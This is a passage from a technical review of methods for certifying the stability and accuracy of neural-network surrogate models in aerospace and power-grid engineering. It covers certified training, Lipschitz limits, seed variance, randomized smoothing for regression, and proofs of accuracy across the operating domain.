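The result limits how common violations are. It does not limit how large they are, and with 216 inputs the largest changes occur in a minute part of the set. To see this, take an output that depends linearly on the loads, and suppose that each load can raise or lower it by up to c. If the errors are independent and uniform, each load's contribution has a variance of c²/3. The variances add up, so the total change has a standard deviation of

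√(216 · c²/3) = c√72 ≈ 8.5c.

At the worst corner of the set, every load pushes the output in the same direction, and the change is 216c. Dividing the two gives

216c / (c√72) = √(3 × 216) ≈ 25 standard deviations.

The largest change found in a million random samples is typically about 5 standard deviations, or a fifth of the worst case. If the true worst case were a 25% change and the tolerance 5%, a million samples would find no violation about three times out of four. The chance that a single sample reaches even half the worst case is less than one in 10³⁵. A gradient attack finds the worst case easily on this function, because the sign of each gradient component shows which way to move that load, and moving every load accordingly leads to the worst corner.

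The factor of 25 assumes that all loads matter equally. If load i can change the output by up to cᵢ, the general formula is

√3 × (c₁ + … + cₙ) / √(c₁² + … + cₙ²).

If ten loads share the influence equally, the factor falls to 5.5. If a single load dominates, it is only 1.7, and random sampling works well. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, proved a matching result for classifiers. The random noise needed to change a label is larger than the smallest perturbation that changes it, by a factor that depends on how evenly the inputs influence the result. For a linear classifier with d inputs and randomly chosen weights, this factor is about 0.8√d, up to constants. On the scale of standard deviations used above, this is about 20 for 216 loads. The result extends to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the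 data, and experiments on deep image classifiers agreed with it.

If the real input errors were independent and uniform, a random sample with no violations would give an upper bound, by the rule of three, on how often the model exceeds its tolerance in service. For a maintenance forecast, this frequency may matter more than the worst combination of errors. (Whether all 216 errors could combine that way in flight is a separate question.) But a random sample with no violations is very weak evidence of local stability when many inputs affect the prediction.

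### Retraining with perturbed examples

Ducoffe's November 2024 slides give the stability accuracy of Airbus's models, the share of points that pass, as about 40%. They also report that most of the outputs were naturally robust and that about 40% of the outputs, roughly 32 of the 81, caused the instability. The slides list data augmentation, limits on the weights and certified training as three ways to train for stability.

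Data augmentation adds perturbed copies of the training examples. The same network processes the original loads x and a perturbed version x′, and training lowers the sum of the two errors. The target stress at x′ is hard to choose because the simulation has only been run at x. The slides describe two options, which are to keep the original stress y or to clip the network's own prediction at x′ to the permitted band.

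Suppose the known stress is 100 and the band is 95 to 105. If the network predicts 103 at x′, training penalises an error of 3 with the original target and no error with clipping. If it predicts 108, training penalises an error of 8 with the original target and 3 with clipping. Clipping seems better for a physical model, since the stress changes with the loads and keeping the original target trains the network to ignore that. A fresh simulation at x′ would be better than either, but it requires a run for each added example.

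If the perturbed copies come from an attack, the network learns to resist that attack. This can lower the worst case found by more than the true worst case, so a retrained model needs to be verified from scratch. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) used attacks during training to make regression networks that steer a drone less steep, and then tried to verify a limit on the steepness. This property compares two outputs of the same network, which standard tools handled poorly. The researchers also had to train on normalised data and then build the normalisation into the network as extra layers at the start and end, so that training and verification could use the same model.

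### Limiting the weights

Constraining each layer's weights limits the network's Lipschitz constant. Unlike augmentation, this gives a guarantee at every input, not just near the training data.

The limit makes the network less accurate when the true stress changes faster than the limit allows. Suppose the true stress rises from 0 to 3 as a load goes from 0 to 1, and the network's output may rise by at most 2 per unit of load. However well the network is trained, its output must be wrong by at least 0.5 at one end of the range or the other.

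*Neural-ESO* (2026) measured this trade-off on a controller with a learned component. The error is the distance from the intended path, and "shifted conditions" in the table are conditions unlike those in training.

| Lipschitz limit | Mean error, normal conditions | Mean error, shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 cm | 1.69 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 cm | 0.63 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.37 cm | 1.53 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 cm | 2.59 cm |

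With the tightest limit the network could not fit the data, and with the loosest it overreacted to noise. Going from 2.0 to 1.0 reduced the error in both normal and shifted conditions, so tightening the limit on the weights does not always reduce accuracy. Going further to 0.5 more than halved the error in shifted conditions but made the network less precise in normal use. The researchers chose 1.0 because they gave priority to normal use.

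A single limit also has to work for every input and output. Airbus's difficult outputs may be difficult because the true stresses there change sharply with the inputs, and a limit strict enough to make those outputs pass could worsen predictions that were good before.

### Certified training

Certified training puts the proved bound itself into the loss. Ducoffe (2025), in *Introducing DECOMON*, a tutorial on Airbus's open-source verification library, shows how this works for regression. At each training step, the library takes the perturbation set around x and computes a proved lower limit L and a proved upper limit U on the output. The loss adds a penalty whenever one of these leaves the permitted band. A simple version is

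loss = (f(x) − y)² + λ · [max(U − (y + τ), 0) + max((y − τ) − L, 0)]

where y is the known stress, τ is the tolerance and λ sets how much stability counts against accuracy. If the penalty reaches zero at a training point, every input in the set around that point provably gives an output within τ of the known value. L and U depend on the weights through simple arithmetic, so training can lower the penalty by gradient descent like any other loss.

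Training can reduce the proved bound in two ways, and only one of them is harmless. Consider two networks for positive loads:

f(x) = 3 · max(x, 0)  and  g(x) = 5 · max(x, 0) − 2 · max(x, 0).

The functions f and g give the same output for every load. For loads between 0.9 and 1.1, interval arithmetic puts f between 2.7 and 3.3, which is exact. For g, it treats the two terms separately and gives a wider range, 2.3 to 3.7. Certified training would push g towards f, reducing the proved bound on the change in output from 0.7 to 0.3 without changing any predictions. Once training has removed all of this excess width, it can lower the bound further only by making the function flatter, which improves stability but eventually reduces accuracy.

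Ducoffe recommends training with interval arithmetic, or with a hybrid called CROWN-IBP that uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and linear relaxation for the output. Interval arithmetic is the loosest method, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that methods based on it currently give the best results on image classifiers. Training usually starts with the ordinary loss and gradually enlarges the perturbation set, because an untrained network's bounds over the full set are too loose to be a useful target. Some newer methods mix the proved loss with the loss at a point found by an attack. The mixture can be closer to the true worst case than either, but a low value no longer proves that the worst-case loss is low, and the finished network still needs a verifier.

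Airbus tried certified training on five of the problematic outputs, with a separate single-output network for each. Ducoffe's 2024 slides report a "5-10% drop in the fooling rates" (the share of test points at which an attack succeeds) compared with earlier models, including those trained with data augmentation.

The gain is modest. It covers five of about 32 problematic outputs, and a point passes only if all 81 outputs do, so the share of passing points could stay almost the same. The fooling rate also counts only the failures that attacks found. Because the method is meant to lower the proved bound, the number of points that a verifier can prove stable would measure its success more directly. A lower fooling rate is also an improvement only if the mean error hasn't risen much.

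### What certified training did for power-grid models

The clearest recent figures for regression come from power grids. Giraud and colleagues trained networks to predict the voltages across a grid from the demand at each point, once with an ordinary loss and once with CROWN's bound added to it. They compared the largest violation among 5,000 test cases with the upper bound that α,β-CROWN could prove for all demands from 60% to 100% of nominal. The table shows how far a generator's active power exceeds its limits, in grid engineers' "per unit" measure, where one unit is customarily 100 megawatts.

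| Grid | Found, ordinary training | Found, certified training | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

Certified training lowered the proved bound by a factor of 10 to about 800, but the found violations barely changed and got somewhat worse on the two smallest grids. Giraud and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in worst-case violations of one to two orders of magnitude. That is true of the proved bounds, but may not be true of the networks' actual behaviour. For the 793-bus network with ordinary training, the proved bound is 3,820 units, or 382,000 megawatts. This is almost 30 times the total demand on that grid, so the bound is mostly slack, which Giraud and colleagues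 attribute to loose relaxations and time limits on the search. The network's true worst case could be anywhere from 0.75 to 3,820 units, so nobody can say how much certified training lowered it.

The improvement is still useful because, with ordinary training, an engineer knows almost nothing about the worst case on the largest grid. After certified training, the worst case lies between 0.76 and 4.66. That range is narrow enough to plan around, for example by forcing generator settings back inside their limits. Two differences from Airbus's comparison also widen the gap. The input set is a whole operating range rather than a 5% neighbourhood, and the violations were found with test samples rather than attacks.

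Whether the guarantee reduces accuracy depends on the measure. On the 793-bus grid, the predicted schedule's cost moved closer to the optimum, from 97.4% to 98.8%. But the match between predicted power and actual demand at individual points fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power, and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power, which supports the voltage. On the 300-bus grid, the schedule got slightly worse and the local match slightly better. Judging the largest network by schedule cost alone would miss its loss of local accuracy. Training that network with the guarantee took 28 hours instead of 20.

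Training can also be designed to make verification faster. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) added penalties for wide interval bounds on the hidden units and for the number of ReLUs that could be either on or off. This cut exact mixed-integer solving time by up to four orders of magnitude, with competitive accuracy. Tsay wanted to optimise over surrogates, for instance to find the best design, rather than certify them, so the method does not penalise an output that changes too much. But the solver uses the same kind of encoding as Airbus's exact step, and such penalties might well have shortened the 307 seconds that the last 23 points took.

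### The trade-off in accuracy

Certified training usually reduces the accuracy of image classifiers a lot, but this finding needs checking before it is applied to stress models. The perturbations considered for a classifier can include changes that make images hard to tell apart. A physical quantity, however, normally changes smoothly, so a model of it can be both accurate and stable if the tolerance allows for the quantity's true slope.

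The work on classifiers is more useful for its lessons about method. Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers compare training methods at a single hand-picked trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. They instead searched for the best achievable combinations of the two for each method. With proper tuning, the older methods did much better than their reputation suggested. CROWN-IBP gained almost 6% in ordinary accuracy over earlier published results at a small perturbation size. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that gains at larger perturbation sizes have been only marginal since interval-based training began.

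They also tested the effect of tuning the training settings on the test set and then reporting results on the same set, which is common in this field. Results were always worse when they tuned on separate data, so earlier papers had overstated how well the methods generalise. If Airbus or anyone else adjusted λ until more of 1,000 test points passed, each certificate would still be valid for its own point, but the pass rate would no longer be a fair estimate for new points. Using a fresh set of points for the final count solves this.

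### Variation between training seeds

Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Two networks that differ only in their seeds can be almost equally accurate even when a verifier can prove much more about one than the other.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten image classifiers with different seeds on each of two tasks: recognising handwritten digits and detecting frost in pictures of Mars. They stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

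| Task | Perturbation size | Spread in accuracy | Mean share certified | Spread in share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 0.057 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 0.057 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 0.057 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 0.198 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.198 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. Le and Cao compared them with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. None of the papers reported a confidence interval. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, which is less than the largest spread on either task.

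The 28.9-point spread probably overstates how much the networks differ. On the digit task, the mean share certified drops by about 30 points each time the perturbation size grows by 0.001. A spread of 29 points would therefore result if the networks' robust radii differed by only about 0.001, or 14%. Most images are close to the test's pass mark, so small differences between networks produce large differences in the number that pass. The problem remains in engineering, because a tolerance is also a pass mark. But reporting the proved bound for each point, and not just whether it passed, would show whether two models differ much.

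Le and Cao argue that training many networks and keeping the one with the most certificates may not help, because a random seed that gives good results on one set of images may not do so on new data. They split their 100 images into halves and measured the correlation between the networks' results on each half. It was at least 0.97 for digits and ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 for Mars frost, depending on the perturbation size. With only ten networks, though, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to 0.8, so the experiment can't establish that good results fail to carry over.

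They also consider it unsound in principle to choose a seed by its certified robustness, because that amounts to tuning on the test results. This seems too strict for approval. An authority approves one set of weights, and a certificate for those weights holds regardless of how many others the developer discarded. The developer only has to verify the chosen network again on points that were not used to choose it. The spread between seeds matters separately under EASA's objective LM-11, which covers the stability of the learning algorithm.

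Seed variation could also easily explain the difference between Airbus's 442 and 448 failures, which came from one 2-epoch model and one 500-epoch model. So too could it explain a 5–10% drop in fooling rates after retraining, unless the drop holds up over several runs. Le and Cao studied image classifiers, and stress models may vary less. Checking this for a network of Airbus's size would be quick. At 320 seconds per model, verifying ten seeds on all 1,000 points would take less than an hour, plus training time.

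## Certificates obtained by averaging over random noise

The verifiers described so far need a network's weights, and may be unusable on a very large model or on one whose supplier keeps the weights secret. Randomized smoothing only requires running the model. It replaces the model f with its average output under random input noise:

g(x) = E[f(x + e)]

Here E means the average, and e adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each input. A small change in x barely changes the distribution of noisy inputs, so the average cannot change abruptly, even if f does. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing works on any classifier without modifying it, because it treats the model as a black box.

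The certificate applies to g, whose predictions can differ from f's. The small network from the first section, f(x) = 3 · max(x, 0) − 4 · max(x − 1, 0), peaks at a load of 1, so averaging over nearby loads lowers the prediction there. The table uses a tolerance of 1, and its certified radii come from a formula derived below.

| Noise σ | Prediction at a load of 1 | Certified radius | True radius |
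|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.60 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 2.21 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is larger than the original network's true radius. This is possible because the certificate applies to the smoothed network g, not the original. If the original network was accurate, g underestimates the peak stress by 13%, or by 26% with the larger noise. An engineer who certifies g therefore has to install g too, and check its accuracy against the reference.

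### Counting outputs inside a band

A smoothed classifier takes a majority vote among noisy copies of the input, which is impossible when every output is a different number. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, instead set an accepted band of outputs and count how often the noisy outputs land in it. Suppose they do so with probability p. If the input then shifts by a distance R (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the probability stays at or above a chosen level P as long as

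R ≤ σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 99% and P = 90%, the radius is 0.5 × (2.33 − 1.28), or about 0.52.

This result covers a single noisy run of the model. One extreme output can pull an average of many runs out of the band, even if all the other outputs are inside it. RS-Reg deals with this by assuming known limits on the output and, for finite samples, also widening the band.

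α-smoothing uses a trimmed average instead. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (2024), sort the n noisy outputs, discard a share α at each end and average the rest. If at most αn outputs lie outside the band, trimming removes them all, and the average must be inside. Suppose each of 50 runs has a 90% chance of landing in the band. Without trimming, the guarantee needs all 50 to land there, which has a probability of 0.5%. Trimming 20% from each end allows ten misses and raises the probability to 99%. With heavy trimming and many runs, only slightly more than half of the outputs have to land in the band, so the radius in the earlier example rises from 0.52 towards 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

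Even if a certificate of this kind is correct, an individual prediction may leave the band with probability up to 1 − P. The value of p is also an estimate, with its own confidence level. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues tested the method on a model that works out a camera's position from photographs of Cambridge landmarks. They set P at 80% or 90%, but estimated p from only 100 runs, with 75% confidence. The method lowered the certified median error at every perturbation size, though some poorly lit or obstructed photographs got no certificate.

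*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) tested α-smoothing on a mathematical idealisation of very wide networks. The smoothing kept the error under attack stable on one-dimensional data but performed poorly on high-dimensional and real data.

### From output variance to a certified radius

In July 2026, Zhang and Frank published a certificate that uses the variance C of the noisy outputs instead of a count. It limits the change from the smoothed model's prediction, g(x), whereas α-smoothing centres its band on the original model's prediction, f(x).

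Shifting the input by δ has the same effect on the average as keeping the old noise samples and giving each one a new weight,

w = exp(δ·e/σ² − |δ|²/2σ²).

This weight is the probability density of the noisy input after the shift, divided by its density before. The weights average 1, so the change in g is

g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[(f(x + e) − g(x)) · (w − 1)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. These are √C for the first factor and √(exp(|δ|²/σ²) − 1) for the second. Therefore

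|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √(C · (exp(|δ|²/σ²) − 1)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance τ (Zhang and Frank write ε) and solving for the distance gives the certified radius:

R = σ √ln(1 + τ²/C)

If σ = 0.5, τ = 1 and C = 0.25, then R = 0.5 × √ln 5, about 0.63. Zhang and Frank derive the same formula using the calculus of variations, and also find a function that attains the limit, so no one can prove a larger radius from the variance alone.

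The same noisy runs also reveal the gradient of g, which equals E[f(x + e) · e]/σ². Let G be its length. A linear trend with this gradient accounts for σ²G² of the output variance and can change the output by at most GR. Only the rest of the variance can then behave in the worst possible way, and the bound becomes

GR + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

If G = 0.1 in the example, the radius rises from 0.63 to about 0.68. If G is about 0.63, the radius does not improve, because the worst-case function already has that gradient. At G = 1, the largest value this variance allows, the function must be linear and the radius is 1. Since both small and large gradients can help, Zhang and Frank use the least favourable value in the gradient's confidence interval. Another version of the method also uses known limits on the output, such as 0 to 116 years for a person's age, and needs a numerical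 solver.

Engineers have to estimate C and G from random samples, so the certificate is probabilistic. If both were known exactly, all these bounds would be as certain as those from a verifier.

### Results on digits and faces

Zhang and Frank first tested three simple functions of two inputs, for which they could compute the true radius. Every certificate held, and the mean radii were 8% to 141% larger than those of α-smoothing.

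The next experiment used a network that predicts the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10° and 100 test images. With each method at its best noise level, the mean certified radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing, which gave no certificate for six images. A perturbation of size 0.210, spread evenly over the image's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by only about 2 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

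The table shows the mean radii at each noise level. The last column is a rough estimate, back-calculated from the variance-only radii, of the standard deviation of the noisy outputs for one image.

| Noise σ | Variance only | With gradient | α-smoothing | Implied output spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.120 | 3° |
| 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 19° |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 55° |
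| 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0 | 84° |
| 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.207 | 0 | 117° |

(In theory, adding the gradient cannot reduce the radius if the variance estimate is the same, so the first row suggests a numerical or estimation problem.)

The largest radii come from the noise level at which the outputs vary most. Their spread is about 117°, no better than the 104° that random guessing over the full circle would give. A model that ignored the image and guessed at random would get a radius of about 0.27 if its gradient were known to be zero. The increase in radius from 0.120 to 0.210 may therefore mean only that averaging had removed most of the information about the angle.

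The zeros for α-smoothing fit this explanation. At the heaviest trimming tested, about 54% of the noisy outputs must be within 10° of the original network's prediction, and no image met this condition at σ = 0.5 or above. Zhang and Frank treat this as a failure of α-smoothing, but it is also a sign that the noisy outputs no longer agree with the original network. Their objection that α-smoothing centres its band on a model nobody would deploy is fair, but a certificate centred on g needs separate evidence that g is accurate.

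They report that with their method, 95 of the 100 images had both a certified radius of at least 0.15 and a prediction within 10° of the truth, compared with 39 for α-smoothing. However, the appendix describes the scored prediction both as the "clean model prediction" and as the smoothed output. The certificate covers a plain average of the noisy angles, which would be very unlikely to fall within 10° of the truth so often when the outputs are this scattered. The accuracy figure is probably for a different function, such as the original network.

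The second task was to estimate people's ages from photographs with an existing model, which Zhang and Frank did not retrain. With a tolerance of six years, the mean radius was 2.152, against 0.817 for α-smoothing. α-smoothing gave no certificate for 59 of the 100 photographs, so for each one, at least about 46% of the noisy outputs were more than six years from the original prediction. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that larger noise increases the radius but makes the smoothed age estimates less accurate.

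### Attacks inside the certified radius

To see how conservative the certificates were, Zhang and Frank attacked the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5, using about a million model runs per image. The attack succeeded on 82 of the 100 images, at radii that were on average 3.4 times the certified ones. A better attack would succeed at smaller radii, so 3.4 is an upper limit on the average conservatism for those images. (The appendix gets this backwards when it states that a weak attack may underestimate the true radius.)

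The attack failed on the other 18 images up to its search limit of 5, and their true radii are unknown. Their certified radii averaged about 0.2, so their ratios would average at least 25, and including them would more than double the overall figure.

For two of the 82 images, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius. The certified radii were 2.6 and 1.5 times as large as those at which the attack worked. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error and note that 95% confidence allows about five failures in 100.

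Their confidence intervals are asymptotic, meaning they rely on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity. The approximation can fail badly when large outputs are rare. Suppose a model's noisy output is constant, except that one run in 100,000 jumps by 1,000. The true variance is about 10, but 90% of the time a sample of 10,000 runs contains no jump and gives an estimated variance of zero. In those cases, the nominal 95% interval is wrong and the certified radius is unlimited. For outputs with known limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals that are valid at any sample size, but they are wider. The version that uses output limits also treats the sample mean as exact.

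A difference in how angles were averaged may help explain the two failures, in addition to estimation error. The certificate treats angles as ordinary numbers, so 175° and −175° average to 0°. The attack averaged them around the circle, which gives 180°. The attack therefore targeted a slightly different function from the certified one, so its success does not necessarily refute the certificate.

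Finding two failures where five were allowed is also only limited reassurance, because most of the certificates seem to have considerable slack. Many would remain true even if the variance estimate were somewhat too low, and an attack can expose only errors large enough to use up all the slack.

### Repeatability, confidence and cost

The exact average g is a deterministic function, as *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) points out for classifiers, but nobody can compute it for most neural networks. The installed software would instead average N random runs, so its answer would differ slightly each time. The typical error is √(C/N). With C = 0.25, this is 0.005 for 10,000 runs and 0.11 for 20. The tolerance has to allow for this error.

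Engineers could make the predictions repeatable by storing a fixed list of noise values. The software would then average over that list, and the certificate for g would not automatically cover this finite average at every input. Someone who knew the list could search for an input where the finite average is unusually far from g.

The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. Zhang and Frank used 90% in their main comparisons, which would allow about 100 false certificates among 1,000 test points. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 are true, an engineer could require 99.995% confidence in each. Asymptotic intervals are least reliable at such extreme levels. α-smoothing can use exact intervals because it only counts how many outputs land in the band, but individual predictions can still fall outside the band even when a certificate holds.

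Each of Zhang and Frank's digit certificates took 5 to 10 seconds on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying a classifier this way usually takes tens of thousands of model runs per input. Full verification of Airbus's stress network took about a third of a second per point and left no statistical doubt, so smoothing has little to offer for a network of that size. Smoothing also requires many runs for every prediction in service. If a surrogate is 10,000 times faster than its simulation, averaging 10,000 runs one after another takes as long as running the simulation once.

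These certificates are also difficult to use in engineering because they limit the combined size of all the input changes, while sensor requirements usually limit each input separately. If 216 loads all change by the same amount, the combined size is √216, or about 14.7, times the change in each. A radius of 0.63 would then guarantee stability only for changes of up to 0.043 per load.

### The nearest engineering uses

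A limited literature search found no smoothing certificate for an engineering surrogate, such as a stress or braking-distance model. Apart from the camera study, the closest application is predicting vehicle paths. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) averaged 20 noisy runs and measured the error under attack, which provides test evidence but not a proof.

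On recordings from German roundabouts, changing a vehicle's past track by up to 0.25 metres raised one model's average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Adding noise to the vehicle's control inputs, in both training and use, reduced the error under attack to 0.49 metres but raised the error without an attack to 0.38 metres. Smoothing can make a model less robust if the model has not learned to handle the noise. With more noise and no retraining, the error under attack rose to 10.6 metres.

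Averaging also works poorly for predictions with several distinct outcomes. If a vehicle might turn left or right, the average path could go straight ahead into an obstacle. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) extends α-smoothing to models with random outputs by dividing the possible outputs into groups and averaging within each group.

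## From individual test points to the whole operating domain

A local certificate covers only the perturbation set around one test point. Suppose each perturbation set spans a tenth of every input's range. With five inputs, one set fills 0.1⁵ of the operating domain, so 1,000 certified points cover at most 1% of it. With 216 inputs, as in Airbus's stress model, they cover at most one part in 10²¹³.

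Measuring coverage by volume exaggerates the problem if real inputs cluster around the test points. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) measures coverage by probability instead. It shows that proofs over some regions can tighten a statistical limit on a network's error, and that the improvement depends on the probability that a random input falls in one of those regions. Engineers can estimate this probability by taking fresh inputs from service and calculating the fraction that fall inside an existing certified set.

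With many input variables, the count is likely to be low, because a new input has to be close to the same test point in every variable. If each of 216 loads independently had a 90% chance of being close enough to a given test point, all of them would be close enough for about one new input in 8 billion. With 1,000 test points, this would rise to about one in 8 million. Strong correlations between the loads would raise these chances.

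### From stability to correctness

Even if stability certificates covered the whole domain, the predictions could still be wrong. The first section limited the error at a nearby input x′ with a three-term inequality, which comes from writing that error as

f(x′) − r(x′) = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [f(x) − r(x)] + [r(x) − r(x′)]

where f is the model and r the reference. This always holds, because the added terms cancel. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and so

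error at x′ ≤ proved change in the model + measured error at x + change in the reference.

To use this inequality across a whole domain, engineers need evidence for every term at every test point.

| Term | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Change in the model | A verifier, for every input in the set |
| Error at the test point | One run of the reference at x |
| Change in the reference | A physical law, a known limit on the slope, or monotonicity plus runs at the corners of the set |

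The last term is usually the hardest to obtain. Running the simulation at a few more points does not supply it, because those runs cannot bound the changes they reveal. The inequality also leaves out the simulation's error relative to a real wing or bearing, which engineers have to establish separately.

The small network from the first section shows how the terms add up. It predicts a stress of 3x for a load x between 0 and 1. Suppose the true stress is 2x and the test point is a load of 0.5, where the model predicts 1.5 instead of 1. The table gives the result for sets of different half-widths around that point.

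| Half-width | Change in the model | Error at the test point | Change in the reference | Bound on the error | True largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The bound is loose on wide sets because it adds the change in the model's output to the change in the reference as if they went in opposite directions. Here both rise with the load, so they mostly cancel in the error. Even for a perfect model, whose error is zero everywhere, the inequality gives a bound of twice the change in the reference.

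Smaller sets reduce the waste. If the model's slope is at most L, the reference's slope is at most K, and the measured error is e, then the half-width can be up to

(E − e) / (L + K)

for an error limit of E. With E = 1 in the example, this is 0.5/5 = 0.1, although the true error stays within the limit up to a half-width of 0.5. Sets five times narrower than necessary cost little with one input. With five inputs, they mean 5⁵, or 3,125, times as many sets.

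### Proving an error limit in every cell

Engineers can divide the whole domain into adjoining cells instead of certifying only the regions around test points. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace does this. For each cell, the engineers use a verifier based on abstract interpretation to try to prove that the network's error is below a threshold everywhere inside. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data and divide the cell further, using heuristics to keep the amount of new data small. Collins demonstrated the method on a neural network that performs an avionics function.

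The corner argument used earlier for braking distance shows why smaller cells need new data. For a reference that is monotone in every input, with values r(a) at the cell's lowest corner and r(b) at its highest, the error stays within E throughout the cell if

r(b) − E ≤ f(x) ≤ r(a) + E for every x in the cell.

This is an ordinary rule that keeps the network's output within a range. If r(a) = 100, r(b) = 106 and E = 5, the output has to stay between 101 and 105. If r(b) is 112, the output would have to be at least 107 and at most 105, which is impossible for any network. The engineers then have to split the cell and run the reference at the new corners.

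A cell can also fail because the verifier's bound is loose, and splitting helps with this too. If the network really is wrong somewhere in the cell, splitting narrows the fault to a smaller and smaller region, where a search should find a counterexample.

Refining only the cells that fail takes far fewer checks than refining every cell. For example, five inputs with four divisions each give 1,024 cells. If 51 of them fail and the engineers halve each of those along every input, they get 1,632 new cells, for 2,656 checks in total. Using eight divisions per input everywhere would take 32,768 checks.

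However, splitting may never finish on its own, because each smaller cell can remain undecided where the network's error is almost exactly at the limit. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for classifiers, where a region on a decision boundary can repeatedly give "unknown". The paper covers VERAPAK, a verification framework that divides the input space and combines proofs with attacks. A claim about the whole domain depends on the code that does the dividing, because a cell that the code drops by mistake has no proof. The researchers therefore used the proof tool Dafny on a formal model of that code, then used tests to compare the model with the real implementation.

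### Why the method needs few inputs

Clavière presents the method for networks with low-dimensional, well-defined and bounded inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten gives 100,000 cells for five inputs, but 10²¹⁶ for Airbus's 216 loads. Even halving each range once would give 2²¹⁶ cells, which is still far too many. The method could still work there if the output depended strongly on only a few inputs, because the engineers could then leave the other ranges undivided.

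Verification on the scale of 100,000 cells is realistic. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) divided the starting positions in an aircraft collision-avoidance problem into 198,764 parts and enclosed each in a five-dimensional box. The boxes were independent problems that could run in parallel, and smaller boxes gave more precise results. The researchers had fixed the initial speeds of both aircraft, though, so covering a range of speeds would have multiplied the count again. (When the inputs can take only a limited number of separate values, engineers can check every one, as in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.)

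Under EASA's guidance, test data should also cover the whole operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), develops a method for this that counts a cell of the domain as covered if at least one executed test scenario falls inside it. The paper acknowledges that such coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. A stable prediction at one point in a cell does not prove that the model is stable throughout the cell, unless the perturbation set around that point fills the cell.

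DLR also reviews how the ForMuLA project on bearing life handled coverage. ForMuLA proposed dividing the domain and checking that each part has enough examples. But it demonstrated this only for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by looking at a plot.

### Inputs that never occur together

The usual way to define an operating domain is to take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. Liu points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that sensor readings of the same physical environment are often strongly correlated, so the resulting box contains many combinations that never occur, and a counterexample at one of these is useless for approval.

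If both loads in the invented stress law from earlier, 3a − 2b, range from 0 to 20, the stress varies from −40 to 60 over the whole box. Now suppose the two loads never differ by more than 2, because the same gust causes both. The highest stress is then 24, at a = 20 and b = 18, and the lowest is −4. A requirement that the stress stay below 30 holds for every pair of loads that can occur, but a verifier that checks the whole box would correctly refute it.

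More inputs make this much worse. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and all of them always lie within 0.1 of each other, the combinations that can occur fill 19% of the box for two inputs but only 0.05% for five. Almost all the cells in a five-input grid would be irrelevant, and the verifier would spend most of its time on them.

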